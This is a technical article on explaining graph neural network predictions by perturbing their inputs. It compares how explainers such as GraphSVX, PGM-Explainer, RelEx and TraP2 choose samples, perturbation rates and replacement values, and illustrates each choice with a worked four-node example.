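# Explaining graph neural networks by perturbing their inputs: choice of samples and limits of black-box access

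## Graph neural networks and what it means to explain one prediction

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Molecules fit this form, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and so do payment networks and power grids. The model learns from examples to predict something about single nodes, links or whole graphs. Its predictions come without reasons, which tools called explainers try to supply afterwards. Perturbation-based explainers make changes to the input graph (perturbations), such as deleting an edge or altering a node's features, run the trained model on the changed graphs, and infer from the outputs which parts of the original mattered.

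### Message passing

Two tables of numbers describe the input. In the notation of *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026), these are a feature matrix X and an adjacency matrix A. X has one row per node and one column per feature. In a molecule, for example, a row of X might record which element an atom is. A has an entry for each pair of nodes, which is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not.

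The usual way of computing on such an input is message passing, a scheme under which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) brought together at least eight earlier models. Every node carries a list of numbers, its representation or embedding, which starts out as its features. Each layer of the network then revises all the representations in three steps, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, write as follows:

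$$m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij})$$

$$M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l} : j \in N(i)\})$$

$$h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$$

Here h is a representation, l counts layers, r is the type of relation between nodes i and j, and N(i) is the set of i's neighbours. Each neighbour sends a message, and the node pools the messages and combines the result with its own previous representation. Architectures differ in how they define these three functions. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes the graph convolutional network (GCN) as passing on each neighbour's representation unchanged and averaging them. The graph attention network learns how much weight to give each message.

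A graph with four nodes is small enough to work through by hand. Let edges join a to b, a to c, and c to d, and let each node have a single feature, with value 0 for a, 2 for b, 4 for c and 8 for d. Each message is the neighbour's current value, the pooling step averages the messages, and the update averages that result with the node's own value. A real network also applies learned weights and a nonlinear function. In the first layer, a receives 2 and 4, which average to 3, and averaging that with its own 0 gives 1.5. Node b receives only a's 0 and drops from 2 to 1. Node c receives 0 and 8, which average to 4, so it stays at 4. Node d receives 4 and drops from 8 to 6. In the second layer, a receives 1 and 4, which average to 2.5, and averaging that with its own 1.5 gives 2.

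No edge joins d to a, so d's feature has no effect on a after one layer. It reaches a in the second layer, through c. If d had started at 0, c would have been 2 after the first layer and a would have been 1.5 after the second. A fifth node connected only to d would need a third layer to affect a. Information travels one edge, or hop, per layer, so a network with L layers can use only information within L hops of the target node. The nodes and edges within that distance form the target's computation graph. Ying and colleagues start by observing that this graph and its features fully determine the prediction at the node, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the input graph, which may be very large.

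That saving applies to node classification, where the model assigns a class to each node, typically within one large graph. In graph classification, the data are many separate graphs, each with one label. After the last layer, a readout function pools all the node representations into one summary of the graph. Each representation still depends only on nodes within L hops, but the prediction depends on every node in the graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) handles both tasks with the same formulas by treating the neighbourhood around a target node as a separate graph. Predicting links and continuous quantities is common in practice, but Nerini and colleagues note that work on explainers has mostly neglected these tasks.

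### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of one prediction is usually either a small subgraph, sometimes with a short list of node features, or a score for every edge that ranks the edges by importance. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, turn scores into a subgraph by keeping the edges that score above a threshold or rank highest. A set of scores, one per edge, is called an edge mask. The mask is hard if every score must be 0 (edge dropped) or 1 (edge kept), and soft if scores can also fall in between.

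An explanation has to match how the model works, which may not be how an expert would expect. MUTAG, a widely used dataset, labels molecules by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and chemists know that nitro groups (NO₂) can be responsible. A network trained on it might reach the right labels through some other regularity in the data. A faithful explanation would then have to identify that regularity and leave out the nitro group. Researchers agree on little beyond this principle, and in July 2026 Nerini and colleagues still found no consensus on what makes a graph explanation good.

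Part of the trouble is that "which edges mattered?" has two readings. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, define both. A factual explanation is the smallest subgraph on which the model still makes its original prediction. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the graph that makes the prediction flip, where size usually means the number of edges altered. In symbols, with Φ for the model and G for the input:

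$$\text{factual:}\quad \arg\min_{G' \subseteq G} |E(G')| \quad \text{subject to } \Phi(G') = \Phi(G)$$

$$\text{counterfactual:}\quad \arg\min_{G'} \mathrm{dist}(G, G') \quad \text{subject to } \Phi(G') \neq \Phi(G)$$

The four-node graph shows how the two can differ. Suppose the model multiplies a's final value by 0.3, uses the result as the probability that a belongs to the class "yes", and predicts "yes" when that probability is above 0.5. On the full graph the probability is 0.6. When an edge is deleted, the model averages over the remaining neighbours, and a node with no neighbours receives 0. The last two rows of numbers below each edge's probabilities are differences from 0.6.

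| | a–b | a–c | c–d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with this edge deleted | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Probability with only this edge kept | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Drop from 0.6 on deletion | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Drop from 0.6 when kept alone | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The factual explanation is a–c, which on its own yields the original 0.6. There are two counterfactual explanations of equal size, because deleting either a–c or c–d takes the probability below 0.5. Deleting c–d from the full graph therefore flips the prediction, even though the factual explanation also lacks c–d and preserves it. This happens because node b has a low value, which lowers a's average enough to flip the prediction when d's contribution is missing. The factual explanation leaves out a–b as well, so b no longer lowers the average.

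With real data, sometimes only one of the readings can be tested sensibly. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power grids, takes the lines that tripped during a cascading failure as the true explanation. It makes sense to remove those lines from the grid and run the model again, but not to run the model on those lines alone, since a handful of disconnected lines is no longer a power grid. Where both tests make sense, an explainer can look for subgraphs that are both sufficient and necessary, as *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) does by combining factual and counterfactual reasoning.

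### Two fidelity scores

Each reading has a score to go with it, and the last two rows of the table have already computed them for single edges. Write S for the explanation of a graph G, and f(G)<sub>y</sub> for the probability that the model gives to y, the class it originally predicted. Averaged over N graphs, the versions in Yuan and colleagues' survey are:

$$\text{deletion fidelity (Fidelity+)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\right]$$

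$$\text{sufficiency fidelity (Fidelity−)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\right]$$

A good explanation has high deletion fidelity, because removing it greatly weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency fidelity, because the explanation alone is enough to preserve the prediction. A second version of each score replaces the probability with 1 if the predicted label matches and 0 if it doesn't. This version is less precise, because deleting a–c and deleting c–d would count the same when both flip the label, even though one changes the probability twice as much.

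Both scores depend on the size of the explanation. An explanation that includes the whole graph has a sufficiency fidelity of zero, which is a perfect score. Yuan and colleagues therefore advise comparing explainers at equal sparsity, which is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out.

Papers are hard to compare because they use different names for these scores and differ on whether higher or lower is better. *BAGEL* (2022) calls the two scores "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency". Kosan and colleagues use "sufficiency" for the share of graphs whose label stays the same when only the explanation is kept, so for factual explanations higher is better, whereas lower is better for Fidelity−. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines degrees of sufficiency and necessity, both better when high, and combines them with a harmonic mean. Zheng and colleagues list a third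 quantity, Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−. Papers also differ in which class they measure. *GInX-Eval* (2023) uses the change in the probability of the true label, which gives a different number whenever the model's original prediction was wrong.

Taking absolute values of the scores is a bigger problem than the names. *GInX-Eval* and *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) both do this. In the toy graph, a–b and a–c have deletion scores of −0.30 and 0.30. One edge counts against the prediction and the other supports it, but their absolute values are the same. Negative scores also occur in real comparisons. On Graph-Twitter, a dataset of sentences turned into graphs, Yuan and colleagues report a Fidelity− of −0.1085 for the explainer SubgraphX at a sparsity of 0.7, which means that on average the model was more confident given the extracted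 fragment than given the full graph.

### Perturb, query, infer

The scores test an existing explanation. To find one, a method repeats much the same operations. It perturbs the graph, queries the model on the result, and infers importance from the responses. The idea is older than graph networks. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described 26 explanation methods for various kinds of models in one framework and traced their logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. In their account, three choices define a method: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the observations for each feature. Choosing how to remove a feature is difficult on graphs because deleting an edge also changes the averages that include other messages.

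With three edges there are eight subgraphs, and an explainer can try them all. With thirty there are more than a billion. It has to work from a sample, and the most influential idea about what to do with one comes from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* for text, images and tables. A complex model may be far too tangled to describe as a whole and still behave simply near a single input. LIME draws perturbed copies of that input, each recorded as a string of ones and zeros for the parts kept and dropped, and asks the model about each copy. It then fits a surrogate model, ordinarily a linear one with few terms, by minimising

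$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

where f is the original model, g the surrogate, z a perturbed copy, z′ its string of ones and zeros, and D the distance from the original input x. The factor π makes close copies count for more, and σ sets how quickly that weight fades. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. In the graph setting each position in z′ can stand for an edge, and the perturbed copies near the original are the vicinity samples.

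The choice of how close the sampled subgraphs must be to the input can change an edge's apparent importance, as the toy graph shows. A linear surrogate (with a constant term) fitted to all eight subgraphs, equally weighted, has coefficients of about 0.04 for a–b, 0.49 for a–c and 0.11 for c–d. When it is fitted only to the full graph and its three single deletions, the coefficients are −0.30, 0.30 and 0.15. The coefficient for a–b changes sign because that edge raises the probability when it is a's only link and lowers it when a–c is present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. Graphs are prone to this problem. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only if another path exists to close a cycle, a joint effect that a sum of separate edge weights cannot express.

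### The ladder of access

LIME needs only the model's outputs. Other explainers need more, and how much more decides who can use them.

| What the explainer can get | What that permits |
|---|---|
| Predicted labels | Checking whether a perturbation flips the answer |
| Probabilities | Measuring how far each perturbation moves the answer; fitting a surrogate to graded responses |
| Acceptance of fractional edge weights | Querying the model on soft masks, with an edge "half present" |
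| Gradients | Computing how the output would respond to a slight change in every edge at once, and improving a mask step by step |
| Embeddings | Reading the node representations that the layers produce |
| Control of internal messages | Silencing one message inside a layer while the graph itself stays intact |

The order is rough, since a provider could release embeddings without gradients. Query-only access covers the first three rows, because the explainer can submit graphs and read outputs but cannot see inside the model. Even the third row is not always available. Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh (2020) point out in *RelEx* that some popular graph models take a list of existing edges as input instead of an adjacency matrix, and a plain list cannot represent a partial edge.

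Papers use "black-box" and "model-agnostic" for different levels of access. Ribeiro and colleagues use "model-agnostic" for a method that treats the model as a black box, and they count a class probability as ordinary output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box", and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise lists access to log-probabilities separately from black-box access. Ying and colleagues call GNNExplainer model-agnostic because it works with any message-passing architecture, but it optimises its mask by gradient descent, which requires the access described in the fourth row. Zhang and colleagues objected to this and built an explainer that needs only the model's outputs.

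Someone may be limited to the lowest rows for commercial reasons. Casper and colleagues surveyed audits of leading AI systems as of January 2024 and found that developers kept most details private and that outside auditors had, to public knowledge, worked mainly from inputs and outputs. A bank that rents a fraud detector from a vendor could easily be in the same position. For some models, the higher rows do not exist. Zhang and colleagues, for example, also wanted to explain models built from weighted logical rules, which have no gradients. Other people choose the lowest rows because a method that needs only outputs can compare any two models, including ones that nobody has built yet. The drawback, according to Casper and colleagues, is that the findings depend heavily on which inputs the evaluator thought to try.

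## Choosing which perturbed graphs to test

If an explainer makes each sample by deleting every edge independently with probability p, the linear surrogate's coefficient for the edge a–b in the four-node graph approaches −0.3 + 0.75p − 0.15p² as the number of samples grows. The two earlier coefficients, −0.30 and 0.04, both lie on this curve. The coefficient is −0.23 at p = 0.1, crosses zero near p = 0.44, and reaches 0.04 at p = 0.5. Whether the edge counts for or against the prediction therefore depends on the designer's choice of p, even though the model and the graph stay the same.

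The designer also picks which region of the graph can change, the unit of change (a node's features, a whole node or an edge), the number of samples n, how much more to weight close samples than distant ones, and whether the target must stay connected to the rest of each sample. Five methods from 2020 and 2021 differ on nearly all of these settings.

### Where the samples come from

The perturbed region is usually the target's computation graph. In theory, nodes outside it can't affect the prediction, but an estimate from samples can give them some importance by chance. Duval and Malliaros (2021) found in *GraphSVX* that when they left these nodes in, their explainer wrongly assigned them 8% of the total importance.

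Even within L hops, some edges cannot affect the target. In a two-layer network, a message crossing an edge between two nodes that are both two hops from the target would need a third layer to arrive. *GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) prunes these edges before sampling, removing an average of 78 per target in the citation network Cora. Each edge removed halves the number of possible subgraphs. Duval and Malliaros went further and cut the region to two hops for three-layer models. They report that accuracy held up with far fewer samples, 65 instead of 400 on one synthetic dataset.

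*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) uses the real nodes within N hops of the target as its samples, instead of perturbed copies of the graph. It pairs each node's features with the model's prediction for that node, looks for features that vary with the predictions, and returns the K most informative ones. This requires only one run of the model on the unaltered graph, and no sample can be unrealistic.

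Because GraphLIME uses a node's existing neighbours as samples, it cannot control which features vary. If two words always occur together in neighbouring papers, these samples cannot show which word the model uses, whereas a perturbation could delete one and leave the other. GraphLIME's fitting step tends to keep only one of two such features, and it may keep the wrong one. The number of samples is also limited to the number of neighbours. Since the graph never changes, the method cannot show which edges mattered.

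### What changes in each sample

The other four methods query the model on altered graphs. PGM-Explainer (Vu and Thai, 2020) leaves every edge in place and changes node features. Each node has probability p of having its features replaced by the average over all nodes. This changes nothing when all nodes have the same features, as they do in five of the six synthetic datasets that Vu and Thai used. They mention having implemented other replacements, and presumably used one for those datasets.

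GraphSVX samples coalitions, which in game theory are sets of participating players. Here the players are the other nodes and the target node's features. A node outside the coalition loses its edges, and a feature outside it takes its average value in the dataset. With B features and D nodes there are 2<sup>B+D</sup> coalitions, so Duval and Malliaros vary the features with all other nodes absent, and vary the nodes with all features present. For ten of each, this reduces the number of coalitions from about a million to 2,048. They report identical explanations from fewer samples. However, the scheme cannot detect a feature that matters only when a certain neighbour is present, because it never varies the target's features while any neighbour is present.

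TraP2, from *Perturb More, Trap More* (Ji, Wang and Wu, 2020), is the only one of the five methods that adds edges. Its samples can lose edges, gain edges or both, and some of their features are masked. The paper gives an edge rate of 0.5 for all datasets but does not specify which of the three patterns the experiments used, and the samples depend heavily on that choice. If the method only deletes edges, half of them survive on average. If it both deletes and adds edges, it flips each pair of nodes between "edge" and "no edge" with probability one half, so every pair is equally likely to end up with or without an edge, whatever the input graph. Samples from a 20-node tree, which has 19 edges, would then average 95 edges and retain no information about its structure.

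### Samples that cut off the target

When changes are random, many samples leave the target with no neighbours. The model gives the same answer for all of these, so the queries are wasted. RelEx, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by growing each sample outwards from the target. Each edge that touches the part already selected is added with a fixed probability, so the sample is always connected. In the toy graph, this method can produce six of the eight subgraphs. The other two contain c–d without a–c, and on those the model gives the same output as it would without c–d.

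When samples are grown this way, near nodes appear in more of them than far nodes do. Along a chain, with an 80% chance of including each edge, nodes one, two and three hops away appear in 80%, 64% and 51% of samples. Zhang and colleagues say that the farthest nodes therefore vary most between samples. This is true in the example, because a node varies most when it appears in half the samples. It is not true with a 50% chance per edge, because the farthest node then appears in only one sample in eight. Zhang and colleagues do not report the probability they used.

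It also makes the presence of some edges depend on others. With a 50% chance per edge in the toy graph, the average output is 0.75 for samples that contain c–d and 0.275 for the rest, a gap of 0.475. But adding c–d to a sample that already has a–c raises the output by only 0.225 on average. The rest of the gap comes from a–c, which is present whenever c–d is, so the fitting step has to separate the two edges' effects.

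If a node in the coalition has lost its connection to the target, GraphSVX restores one shortest path between them and gives the nodes along it neutral features. Duval and Malliaros tested this repair on synthetic graphs with planted motifs, which are small patterns that determine the labels and serve as the true explanation. The repair improved performance by 19% on average on two datasets of trees with cycles or grids attached. It made no difference on two others, where most of the true explanation lies one hop from the target.

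Some approaches need less computation. Akkas keeps the disconnected samples, because they show that a second-hop edge does nothing without a first-hop edge, but fills in the known answer instead of running the model. This avoids 20% of the predictions. Ji and colleagues forbid changes to the target's own edges on their tree datasets, where the target has few neighbours and could easily lose the most informative one. However, the effect of those edges then can't be measured, because they are always present.

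| | Region | What changes | Rate | Samples | Connection to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | N-hop neighbours | nothing | none | one per neighbour | not affected |
| RelEx | computation graph | edges | not reported | not reported | always kept |
| PGM-Explainer | computation graph | node features | not reported | 400 to 4,000 | not affected |
| GraphSVX | computation graph and target's features | whole nodes; target's features | smallest and largest coalitions first | 400 to 1,500 with three hops | restored by a shortest path |
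| TraP2 | three hops | edges and features | 0.5 for edges | 1,500 | protected on tree datasets |

### The perturbation rate

A perturbed copy is useful for a local explanation only if it stays close to the original, but some effects appear only when several things change at once. These requirements conflict in the choice of p. The table below shows the tradeoff for 20 nodes that change independently, with 800 samples, the number Vu and Thai used for four of their six synthetic datasets.

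| Perturbation rate p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes changed, on average | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Share of samples with two or fewer changed | 68% | 21% | 3.5% | 0.02% |
| Samples out of 800 in which three given nodes all change | 0.8 | 6.4 | 22 | 100 |

If each node is changed independently with probability p = 0.5, almost none of the sampled graphs are close to the input, and many may be unlike anything in the training data. At p = 0.1, most samples are close to the input, but any three given nodes change together in only about one sample in 1,000.

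The effect of p, the probability of perturbing each node, depends on how the nodes interact. For example, a model might flag an account as fraudulent if at least one of three neighbouring accounts looks suspicious. If all three do, changing one or two of them leaves the flag in place, so only samples that change all three show that the neighbours matter. A linear surrogate then gives each neighbour a coefficient of p² times the full drop in the output, which is 1% of the drop at p = 0.1 and 25% at p = 0.5.

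A stricter model might flag the account only if all three neighbours look suspicious, so that changing any one of them removes the flag. Each neighbour's coefficient is then (1 − p)² times the drop, which is 81% of the drop at p = 0.1 and again 25% at p = 0.5. The neighbours therefore seem 81 times as important in the strict model as in the lenient one at p = 0.1, while the two models get identical explanations at p = 0.5. A low rate finds nodes whose loss alone would change the prediction, which is close to the counterfactual reading, but gives little weight to nodes that can substitute for each other. If the designer also caps the number of changes per sample at two, no sample changes all three neighbours, and the data contain no evidence that the lenient model depends on them.

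One way to avoid choosing p is to average over all of its values. This is what the Shapley value does, a quantity from game theory that Duval and Malliaros and Akkas both estimate. It is the average change in the output when a player joins a coalition, with every coalition size counting equally. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, compute it from an identity that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. If c<sub>i</sub>(p) is the average effect of player i when every other player is missing with probability p, then

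$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 c_i(p)\,dp$$

For a–b in the toy graph, this gives 0.025. Each suspicious neighbour gets one third of the drop in both fraud models, so the Shapley value still does not distinguish the two models. It is also not local, because about half of the weight falls on graphs with most of their parts removed.

The same deletion rate also removes more edges from a larger graph. In Akkas's tests, the two-hop neighbourhoods had 159 edges on average in Cora and 858 in a network of Facebook pages. Deleting edges at p = 0.1 would remove about 16 and 86 of them, so an explainer that uses the same p for every target is much less local for well-connected nodes. Reducing the average to two deleted edges in Cora would require a p of about 0.013, and three given edges would then be deleted together in about one sample in 500,000.

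### Choosing combinations instead of a rate

An explainer need not change nodes independently. GraphSVX samples coalitions in order of size, starting with the full and empty coalitions, then those with one node missing or one node present, then two, until it has used 90% of the budget. If that share runs out partway through a size, it favours nodes it has sampled less. The last 10% of samples are random, with each node kept with probability 0.5.

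With 20 nodes and a budget of 800 samples, all used on nodes, the ordered part has 720 samples. It covers all 422 coalitions with at most two nodes missing or at most two present, and uses the remaining 298 samples on triples. So for each pair of nodes, exactly one ordered sample removes that pair and keeps all the others. If nodes are instead changed independently with probability 0.1, a given pair are the only nodes changed in 1.2 of 800 samples on average, and in none of them about 30% of the time.

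The graph's structure can help to choose which combinations of nodes to test. Among 20 nodes there are 1,140 triples, but if the nodes form a chain, only 18 are connected. Message passing makes interactions between neighbours more likely than interactions between distant nodes, so it makes sense to spend the budget on connected combinations. Heidari and Rabusseau did this for a method that masks node features, starting from a set of base coalitions and adding variants that flip both ends of an edge or all three corners of a triangle. Uniform sampling was already competitive overall, but the added variants raised the cosine similarity between estimated and exact three-way interactions from 0.48 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is the clearest evidence that the trade-off between locality and interactions is partly a result of changing nodes independently. The approach could fail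 for a model whose important interactions link distant parts of the graph.

Weighting helps little when few samples fall near the input. An explainer could draw samples at p = 0.5 to capture interactions and then give more weight to those near the input, as LIME does. But with 20 nodes, only about one sample in 5,000 changes two nodes or fewer, so very few samples would get a large weight. If the weights are chosen to reproduce the distribution at p = 0.1, it takes about 20,000 samples drawn at p = 0.5 to match one drawn at p = 0.1, by the usual measure of effective sample size.

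TraP2 has an elaborate weighting scheme that ends up doing almost nothing. Ji and colleagues assign each sample an "energy level", meant to be higher for larger changes and for changes closer to the target, and divide the sample's weight by it. For a three-layer network, the shares for one, two and three hops work out at 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. The energy itself comes from a similarity function,

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \exp\left(-\cos(u,v)^2/\delta^2\right)$$

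with δ set to 25. Since δ² is 625 and the squared cosine is at most 1, the function never leaves the range from 0.998 to 1. The weights of any two samples therefore differ by less than 1%. In effect, TraP2 fits its surrogate to 1,500 equally weighted samples drawn at a high rate, which is hard to square with its stated aim of tracing the model's behaviour close to the input.

### The number of samples

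Two runs of the same explainer on the same prediction draw different samples and can give different explanations. A node's estimated effect is roughly the average output when the node is unchanged minus the average when it is changed. With 800 samples at p = 0.1, those averages are taken over about 720 and 80 samples. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference is 0.024. At p = 0.5, each average uses about 400 samples and the error falls to 0.014. Outputs usually vary more at the higher rate, though, which offsets some of the gain. Two nodes whose effects differ by 0.02 could easily swap places in the ranking between runs. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

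Estimates of interactions depend much more on which samples happen to be drawn. At p = 0.1, there is a 45% chance that three given nodes never all change together in a run of 800 samples. Each run therefore misses about 510 of the 1,140 possible triples, and the missed triples differ from run to run. A 95% chance of seeing a given triple at least once takes about 3,000 samples, compared with 23 at p = 0.5. A single case is also far too few to measure an interaction, because other nodes will have changed in the same sample.

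These figures suggest setting n according to p and the size of the region. Vu and Thai varied n by dataset, from 400 samples for graphs made from images of digits to 4,000 for one of the synthetic datasets, but they give no rule for choosing it. Heidari and Rabusseau prove a more encouraging result for surrogates built to mirror the graph. If the number of neighbours per node and the surrogate's capacity per edge are both bounded, the number of queries needed to come close to the best such surrogate grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes, not with the number of subgraphs. Even the best such surrogate may be poor if the model relies on long-range interactions.

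Some explainers' results vary much more between runs than others'. Akkas ran each explainer five times on 100 nodes and deleted the ten edges it ranked highest. On Cora, PGM-Explainer's deletion fidelity was 0.133 with a standard deviation of 0.013, and GNNShap's was 0.206 with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. The methods differ in more than their sampling, so the difference in variation cannot be attributed to sampling alone. The scores are also averaged over the 100 nodes, so they can stay the same between runs even when the chosen edges change.

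Heidari and Rabusseau compared GraphSVX's estimates with exact Shapley values on molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset with at most 20 atoms, for which exact values are available. The cosine similarity was only 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.66. They attribute the disagreement to poor convergence. But the exact values came from masking features, while GraphSVX normally disconnects nodes. If they ran GraphSVX in its usual form, that difference may account for some of the disagreement.

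### Tests of the settings

Experiments that change one sampling setting and hold the rest fixed are hard to find. The papers on RelEx, PGM-Explainer and TraP2 do not test other values of p or n. The most detailed comparison is in the appendix to *GraphSVX*, where Duval and Malliaros tested different ways of drawing the same number of coalitions. On Tree-Grid, a tree with planted grids, random coalitions gave an accuracy of 0.64. Putting the smallest and largest coalitions first raised this to 0.79, sampling nodes and features separately raised it to 0.83, and the full scheme reached 0.93. The methods ranked in the same order on the three other synthetic datasets.

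In their tests on Tree-Cycles, more samples did not always improve accuracy, which measures agreement with the planted cycle. Accuracy was 0.83 with 500 samples, 0.95 with 1,500, 0.88 with 3,000 and 0.87 with nearly all coalitions. More samples should bring the estimates closer to the true Shapley values, so the fall after 1,500 suggests that the true values match the cycle less well than a rough estimate does. This may be because the model does not rely on the whole cycle. Someone explaining a real model has no planted motif to compare against, so they could not find the best number of samples this way.

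Akkas provides a more controlled test of which coalition sizes to sample. GNNShap treats edges as players and draws coalitions of every size. For n edges, the share of samples containing s edges is proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), so very small and very large coalitions are still the most common. The comparison method used GraphSVX's sampler in the same software, also with 10,000 samples, but with a maximum coalition size of three.

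| | Cora | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Output change after deleting the top ten edges, all sizes | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Output change after deleting the top ten edges, extreme sizes | 0.200 | 0.168 |
| Output change after deleting the least important 30%, all sizes | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Output change after deleting the least important 30%, extreme sizes | 0.062 | 0.130 |

Both samplers found the important edges about equally well. They differed on the unimportant edges, where a smaller change is better and sampling all sizes did roughly seven to nine times as well. This is probably because a graph that keeps only two or three of its 159 edges rarely has a path from those edges to the target, so the smallest coalitions provide little information about most edges. Rules that favour the smallest and largest coalitions come from tabular data, where a feature can have an effect on its own.

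Akkas found almost no further gain beyond 10,000 samples. On Cora, going from 10,000 to 50,000 samples left the deletion score at 0.206 and changed the other score from 0.009 to 0.008, while the time for 100 explanations rose from 7 to 23 seconds. But 10,000 samples may still be too few to capture interactions between edges, because both scores depend only on how the explainer ranks single edges.

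In a more recent ablation, *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares three ways of drawing the fractional edge weights of soft masks. One draws them all at random between 0 and 1. The other two use an existing explanation and give higher weights to the edges it marks as important. Random weights produced the lowest scores and the largest variation on the datasets tested, which included MUTAG. Drawing the weights from bell-shaped distributions around a high and a low value did best on average. However, the samples then depend on the explanation they are meant to improve. If that explanation omits an important edge, the edge gets low weights in the samples too, and the explainer is less likely to detect its effect at full weight.

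## What removing a node or an edge does inside the model

An explainer must choose how to remove parts of a graph as well as which parts to remove. A graph neural network requires a number for every feature of every node, so the explainer has to replace a removed feature with another value. It can delete an edge from the input, but the model then recomputes averages and weights that also affect the remaining edges. These choices can reverse the apparent effect of a node or an edge.

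### Replacement values for node features

The usual replacements are zero, the mean over all nodes, and a random value. In the four-node graph, the original probability is 0.60 and the mean feature is 3.5. Replacing one node's feature at a time gives these results:

| Node whose feature changes | b (value 2) | c (value 4) | d (value 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after replacement by zero | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
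| Probability after replacement by the mean | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Node b supports the prediction if the explainer replaces a node's value with zero, but counts against it if the explainer uses the mean instead. Node c matters twice as much as d with zero, but less than half as much with the mean, because the size of the response depends on how far a node's value is from its replacement, and c's value of 4 is close to the mean.

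Replacing a feature with zero can be misleading when zero is also a real value. Node a's feature is already 0, so the replacement changes nothing and a seems irrelevant. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this ambiguity for neural networks in general. Any replacement has to be a legal input value, so it can always coincide with a real one.

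*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Feature propagation in Learning on Graphs* (2021) compares ways to fill in missing features, and notes that in networks that average over neighbours, zeros shrink the averages and random values corrupt them. A network can learn to ignore zeros if they stand for missing values in its training data, but an explainer usually queries a model that had no such training. Random replacements avoid relying on a single reference value, but each response then depends partly on which value was drawn, so the explainer needs more samples.

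Replacing a node's features with the mean changes nothing when all nodes have the same features. A milder form of this problem occurs with images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an image region whose colour equals the mean pixel value gets a score of zero, whatever its role in the prediction.

Vu and Thai report accuracies from 0.878 to 0.965 for PGM-Explainer on the five synthetic datasets with constant features. Their stated method, replacing features with their mean, could not have produced these results because it leaves constant features unchanged. No node would have shown a statistical link to the target, and the ranking of nodes would have been arbitrary. They must have used another replacement on these datasets.

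Later code suggests which replacement Vu and Thai used. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.explain.pgm_explainer* sets each feature of a perturbed node to 0 or 1 at random by default, with the mean as an option. A script in another group's repository, *pgm_explainer.py*, has the same default and can instead multiply each feature by a random factor between 0 and 2. Both random replacements can change constant features, though multiplying leaves zeros unchanged. Other people wrote or adapted this code, so it isn't proof of what Vu and Thai ran.

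Anyone who uses the library's default settings therefore runs a different method from the one in the paper. Both scripts also perturb each node with probability one half and draw 100 samples, far fewer than the 400 to 4,000 in the original experiments. Using random zeros and ones can also make a node's measured effect too small. If a node's only feature is 1, half of the draws leave it unchanged, but the code still records the node as perturbed.

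### Two ways to remove an edge

Suppose a node averages three incoming messages with values 3, 6 and 9, which gives 6. An explainer can remove the edge that carries the 9 in two ways. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the node averages 3 and 6 and gets 4.5. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero, so the node averages 3, 6 and 0 and gets 3. The table shows the result for each of the three edges.

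| Message on the removed edge | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average after structural deletion | 7.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Average after message suppression | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The original average is 6, so deleting the edge that carries 6 has no effect, while suppressing its message lowers the average by 2. Deletion shows whether a message is above or below the average of the others, and suppression shows how large it is. Deleting an edge with a below-average message therefore raises the average, but suppressing that message lowers it.

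The same thing happens in the four-node graph. Here suppression silences an edge in both directions and in both layers.

| | a–b | a–c | c–d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after structural deletion | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Probability after message suppression | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Deleting a–b raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.90, while suppressing a–b lowers it to 0.45. Suppression cannot raise the probability here because no feature in this graph is negative. An explainer that uses suppression therefore could not identify any edge that lowers the probability.

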